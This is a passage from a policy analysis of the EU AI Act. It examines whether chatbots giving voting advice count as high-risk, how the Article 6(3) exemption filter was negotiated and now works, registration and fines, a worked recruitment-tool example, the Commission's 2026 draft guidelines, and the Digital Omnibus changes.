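The test showed that the advice was unreliable, but it did not show that voters followed it. A survey described in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) suggests some might. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice and another 18.6% said they might. Among those aged 55 and over, 5.9% said they were likely to.

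The authority concluded that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the requirements for high-risk systems. This is a reasonable policy, and it fits point 8(b) when a product is marketed as a voting adviser, though even then the provider could claim that the product informs voters without trying to influence them. Point 8(b) is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, because it covers only systems *intended* to influence elections or voting behaviour.

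Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies* reports that the authority said chatbots were not developed as voting aids and called on providers to prevent people from using them that way. The authority's statement helps the providers' legal case, because if a chatbot was not made for voting advice, its influence on voters is a side effect, which point 8(b) does not cover. Providers can foresee this use, but foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk. It matters for the risk management of systems that are already classified as high-risk.

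The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they make intended purpose the only relevant factor for Annex III. On that reading, a general chatbot stays outside point 8(b) unless its provider presents it as a way to choose a party. Even the final guidelines would not bind a court, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, so the Court of Justice could still take a broader view.

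Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that repurposes a general chatbot to win over voters becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. A voter who only asks the chatbot for advice has not changed its purpose, so Article 25 does not apply.

The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company or corporate group develops both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. The European Union exempted systems used in the administration of justice from this rule, but not election systems, although both come under point 8. If a Dutch start-up built a voting adviser on another company's model, a Dutch authority would normally supervise it.

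The DSA may do more about general chatbots than point 8(b), because it covers effects on elections as well as intentions. A very large platform that builds a chatbot into its service has to consider how the chatbot could affect elections, whatever the chatbot's purpose. The provider of a standalone chatbot has that duty only if the Commission designates the chatbot under the DSA. Otherwise, the Commission could use its power to update Annex III to add voting advice as a separate use. It would have to define that use by what the chatbot does when a voter asks for advice, since another entry based on the provider's intentions would leave the same gap.

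## What survived of the filter in the final Act and how it works in 2026

Negotiators quietly dropped the recommender entry, but they took two trilogues to settle the filter. Parliament's text had required a provider to judge how large a risk was, while the final Act mainly requires it to show what kind of task its system performs.

### From three conditions to four

By late September 2023, negotiators had a draft that borrowed from both institutions. It appears in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note in which the Council's presidency briefed the member states. Listed systems were high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt one that met any of three conditions:

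- it performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity;
- it did not replace a human assessment, and only confirmed or improved an "accessory factor" of one;
- it performed a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiled people could never be exempt from high-risk classification. Parliament's notification procedure had already been dropped, and the provider would assess its own system, keep a record of the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Authorities could later carry out random checks, order corrections and fine providers that had misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

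The presidency recorded one remaining disagreement, over Parliament's wish to change the three conditions to give providers more flexibility in classifying their systems. This was consistent with the June vote, despite Parliament's reputation for wanting the stricter Act. Parliament's test could exempt any listed system with a low enough risk, whatever its task, and three narrow conditions would have removed most of that flexibility.

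The member states gave the presidency "some flexibilities" on 29 September, according to the Council of the European Union's next note, but these were not enough, and the talks of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement on classification. Parliament's Legal Service produced its critical paper ten days later. The negotiators agreed on the mechanism on 24 October, as the Council recorded the following month.

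Parliament seems to have got part of what it wanted. The final Act omits the words "of low complexity", replaces the "accessory factor" with a broader condition about improving finished human work, and adds a fourth condition about detecting patterns in decisions. The notes don't show who proposed each change, but all of them make it easier for providers to exempt their systems. The Act keeps the ban on exempting systems that profile people.

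### What Article 6(3) exempts

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies if the system meets any of four conditions, which recital 53 illustrates:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or finding duplicate applications.
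- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing the language of a document that someone has already drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. One example is a program that flags grades out of line with a teacher's usual marking.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating documents.

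The final wording could mean that a system that meets one condition counts as posing no significant risk, as in the September draft, or that the provider must also satisfy the general test by showing separately that the risk is not significant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point to the first, more lenient reading, since they allow an exemption if the provider can demonstrate one condition and the system does no profiling.

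The difference could matter for a program that translates documents in asylum cases. Translation is a preparatory task, but a mistranslated date can make a truthful applicant's account seem false. The program is exempt on the lenient reading, but on the stricter one its provider would have to explain why such errors are not a significant risk.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include evaluations of someone's work performance or economic situation. Most of the listed uses in employment, credit and public benefits involve evaluating people, so in those areas the filter exempts little more than clerical tools.

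### Documentation and the Commission's powers

Article 6(4) requires a provider that relies on the filter to document its assessment before the system reaches the market and to hand it over if an authority asks. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026.

The next three paragraphs let the Commission change the four conditions through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection. The September draft let the Commission "update" the conditions without these limits. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months.

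### Registration, checks and fines

Under Article 49(2), the provider must register itself and the exempted system in the EU database before marketing the system. The database is mostly public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk evaluates it against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to get around the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore avoids a fine. Parliament's version had no such exception.

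Article 99 sets the size of the fines under Article 80. The most likely ceiling, which applies to breaches of a provider's main duties, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Digital Omnibus extended the more lenient rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps.

This makes the fine a weak deterrent for small providers. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, exceeds the low estimate of first-year compliance costs (€216,000) only if the company's turnover is above €7.2 million. The authority can also order the company to comply, so cheating may only postpone those costs, but a start-up short of money might settle for a delay.

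For systems that the AI Office supervises, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law.

### Two recruitment tools under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells two products to employers. One sorts incoming files into folders for CVs, certificates and references. The other predicts each applicant's job performance from their CV and test results, and ranks the applicants by the result.

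| Rules | Document sorter | Candidate ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk if it falls under the recruitment entry | High-risk |
| Parliament, 2023 | Probably exempt, after notification | High-risk, unless the provider shows that the risk is not significant |
| Final Act, 2024 | Exempt as a narrow procedural task, if documented and registered | Always high-risk, because it profiles applicants |

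Under the Commission's proposal, a provider could not avoid high-risk classification by arguing that a listed tool was harmless. A file-sorting tool would have fallen outside the high-risk category only if sorting files did not count as recruitment.

Under Parliament's text, either provider could have argued that its product was not high-risk. The sorter's provider could have notified the authority and started selling. The ranker's provider could have claimed that its customers were small firms with few applicants, so any harm was limited.

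The final Act is stricter than Parliament's text because it removes that argument for the ranker and because its conditions for exemption form a closed list. A system with a listed high-risk use stays high-risk if it is harmless for some other reason. For example, a program that uses people's browsing history to decide who sees an advertisement for weekend work at a bakery is high-risk, because targeted job advertising is a listed use and the program profiles people. This is so even if nobody would lose much by missing the advertisement. Parliament's test could have exempted the program, and so could DOT Europe's proposed limit on the profiling rule.

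The final Act requires less oversight before launch than Parliament's text did. Suppose the provider describes its ranker as a "preparatory task" because a recruiter makes the final choice. Under Parliament's text, the provider would have sent that claim and its reasons to an authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act instead has the provider enter the claim in a database that no official has to read. The authority can still intervene at any time, but employers may already have used the product to reject thousands of applicants.

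Registration has one advantage over Parliament's procedure, under which only authorities would have received the notifications. A rejected applicant, a trade union or a journalist can search the public part of the database and might notice a false description that an understaffed authority missed.

### How the draft guidelines read the filter

The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk classification. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* suggests that the postponement of the high-risk rules may offset the delay. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation on the May draft was extended from June to 23 July, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It appears not to have done so by early December.

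The guidelines are not binding, but Article 80 requires national authorities to use them when evaluating an exempted system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot make a system exempt simply by requiring a person to approve its output. The person's role counts only as evidence about the system's task, for instance that it only prepares files. This defeats the argument that the ranker is harmless because a recruiter decides. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, gives employers the same warning about tools that materially influence their decisions.

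The draft also prevents a provider from dividing a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. If several components jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, even if they are AI agents that coordinate with each other. The law firm Freshfields lists classifying documents into predefined categories as a narrow procedural task, so the document sorter is probably exempt if the company sells it separately. If the sorter feeds the ranker and its choice of files affects the scores, it becomes part of a high-risk system. Even without a ranker, a sorter that labelled its folders "promising" and "unsuitable" would lose its exemption because it would be evaluating applicants.

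A provider might also try to avoid Annex III altogether by calling its product a general assistant. Under the European Commission's draft, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes that use. If the provider presents the product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as intended under the draft. Some general chatbots could therefore come closer to falling under the election entry than the emphasis on intended purpose suggests.

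Lawyers who advise companies think the draft leaves little room for exemptions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) concludes that the four conditions should be interpreted narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says the filter "offers limited relief" to employers, though it expects purely logistical tools to be exempt or not covered. Law firms earn money from compliance work, which gives them some reason to advise caution. Their advice is still evidence against the prediction that companies would opt out whenever they could, at least for companies that pay for lawyers.

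### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have abolished the registration of exempted systems. The Commission argued that these systems posed no significant risk, so making providers register them was a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request.

The argument depends on the provider having classified its system correctly, which registration helps others check. Without the database, an authority would often have had no way to know that there was an assessment to request.

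Parliament rejected the change. Although it had pressed for looser conditions in 2023, it now defended registration, one of the main checks on their use. In its amendments of 26 March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and proposed shortening the form instead. The adopted recital follows Parliament's wording almost exactly.

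The shorter form still leaves out useful information. The European Union dropped the requirements to summarise why the system is not high-risk and to list the member states where it is available. An entry still gives the provider's name, the system's intended purpose and the condition the provider relied on. A trade union could therefore see that a company had registered its ranker as a preparatory task, but not how the company justified this. A Portuguese authority could not tell from the entry whether the system was available in Portugal.

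Authorities can still demand the full assessment. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority. Members of the public have no equivalent right under that article.

The Omnibus left the four conditions, the profiling rule and Article 80 unchanged. It affected the filter mainly through delay, because the new start date of 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, also applies to the classification rules. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, so that duty formally began to apply in August 2026. But it depends on a provider's conclusion under Article 6(3), which does not apply yet, so providers presumably have nothing to register before December 2027.

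The delay also extends an exemption that doesn't depend on risk. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that. Under the Omnibus recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit can keep selling the same type and model. If the company launches its ranker in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can go on supplying private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. AI products tend to change often, so most may not stay exempt for long, but in the first years this exemption could cover more harmful systems than the filter does.

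### Does the loophole charge hold?

The 118 organisations that campaigned against the filter in 2023 objected that providers would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Under the final Act, providers still make the first decision, and they do not have to notify any authority directly. From the campaigners' perspective, the final Act is worse on this point than the text they opposed.

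But providers have much less to decide. A company that scores job applicants or borrowers cannot use the filter, and an authority can more easily establish that a system profiles people than prove that its risk is significant. If authorities check, the charge is now much weaker for these systems.

The concern that providers could use the exemption to avoid the high-risk rules is more convincing for listed uses that involve no profiling. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research facts and law. A research tool for courts may not evaluate anyone, and its provider could call it preparatory because the judge still writes the judgment. But Annex III lists such tools because they help judges prepare. If authorities accepted the provider's argument, much of what this entry covers would be exempt. The rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome weighs against the argument,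 but a provider may sincerely believe that its search results have no such influence.

There is little evidence yet on how providers will behave, because none has had to apply the filter. The appliedAI Institute's figures for German startups don't show this, since the institute did the classifying itself. From December 2027, researchers will be able to count the exempted systems in the public part of the database, by area and by condition. A large number of candidate-screening tools registered as "preparatory" would support the campaigners. A small number would be harder to interpret, because providers that wrongly believe their product is outside Annex III, or that ignore the law, will not appear in the database.
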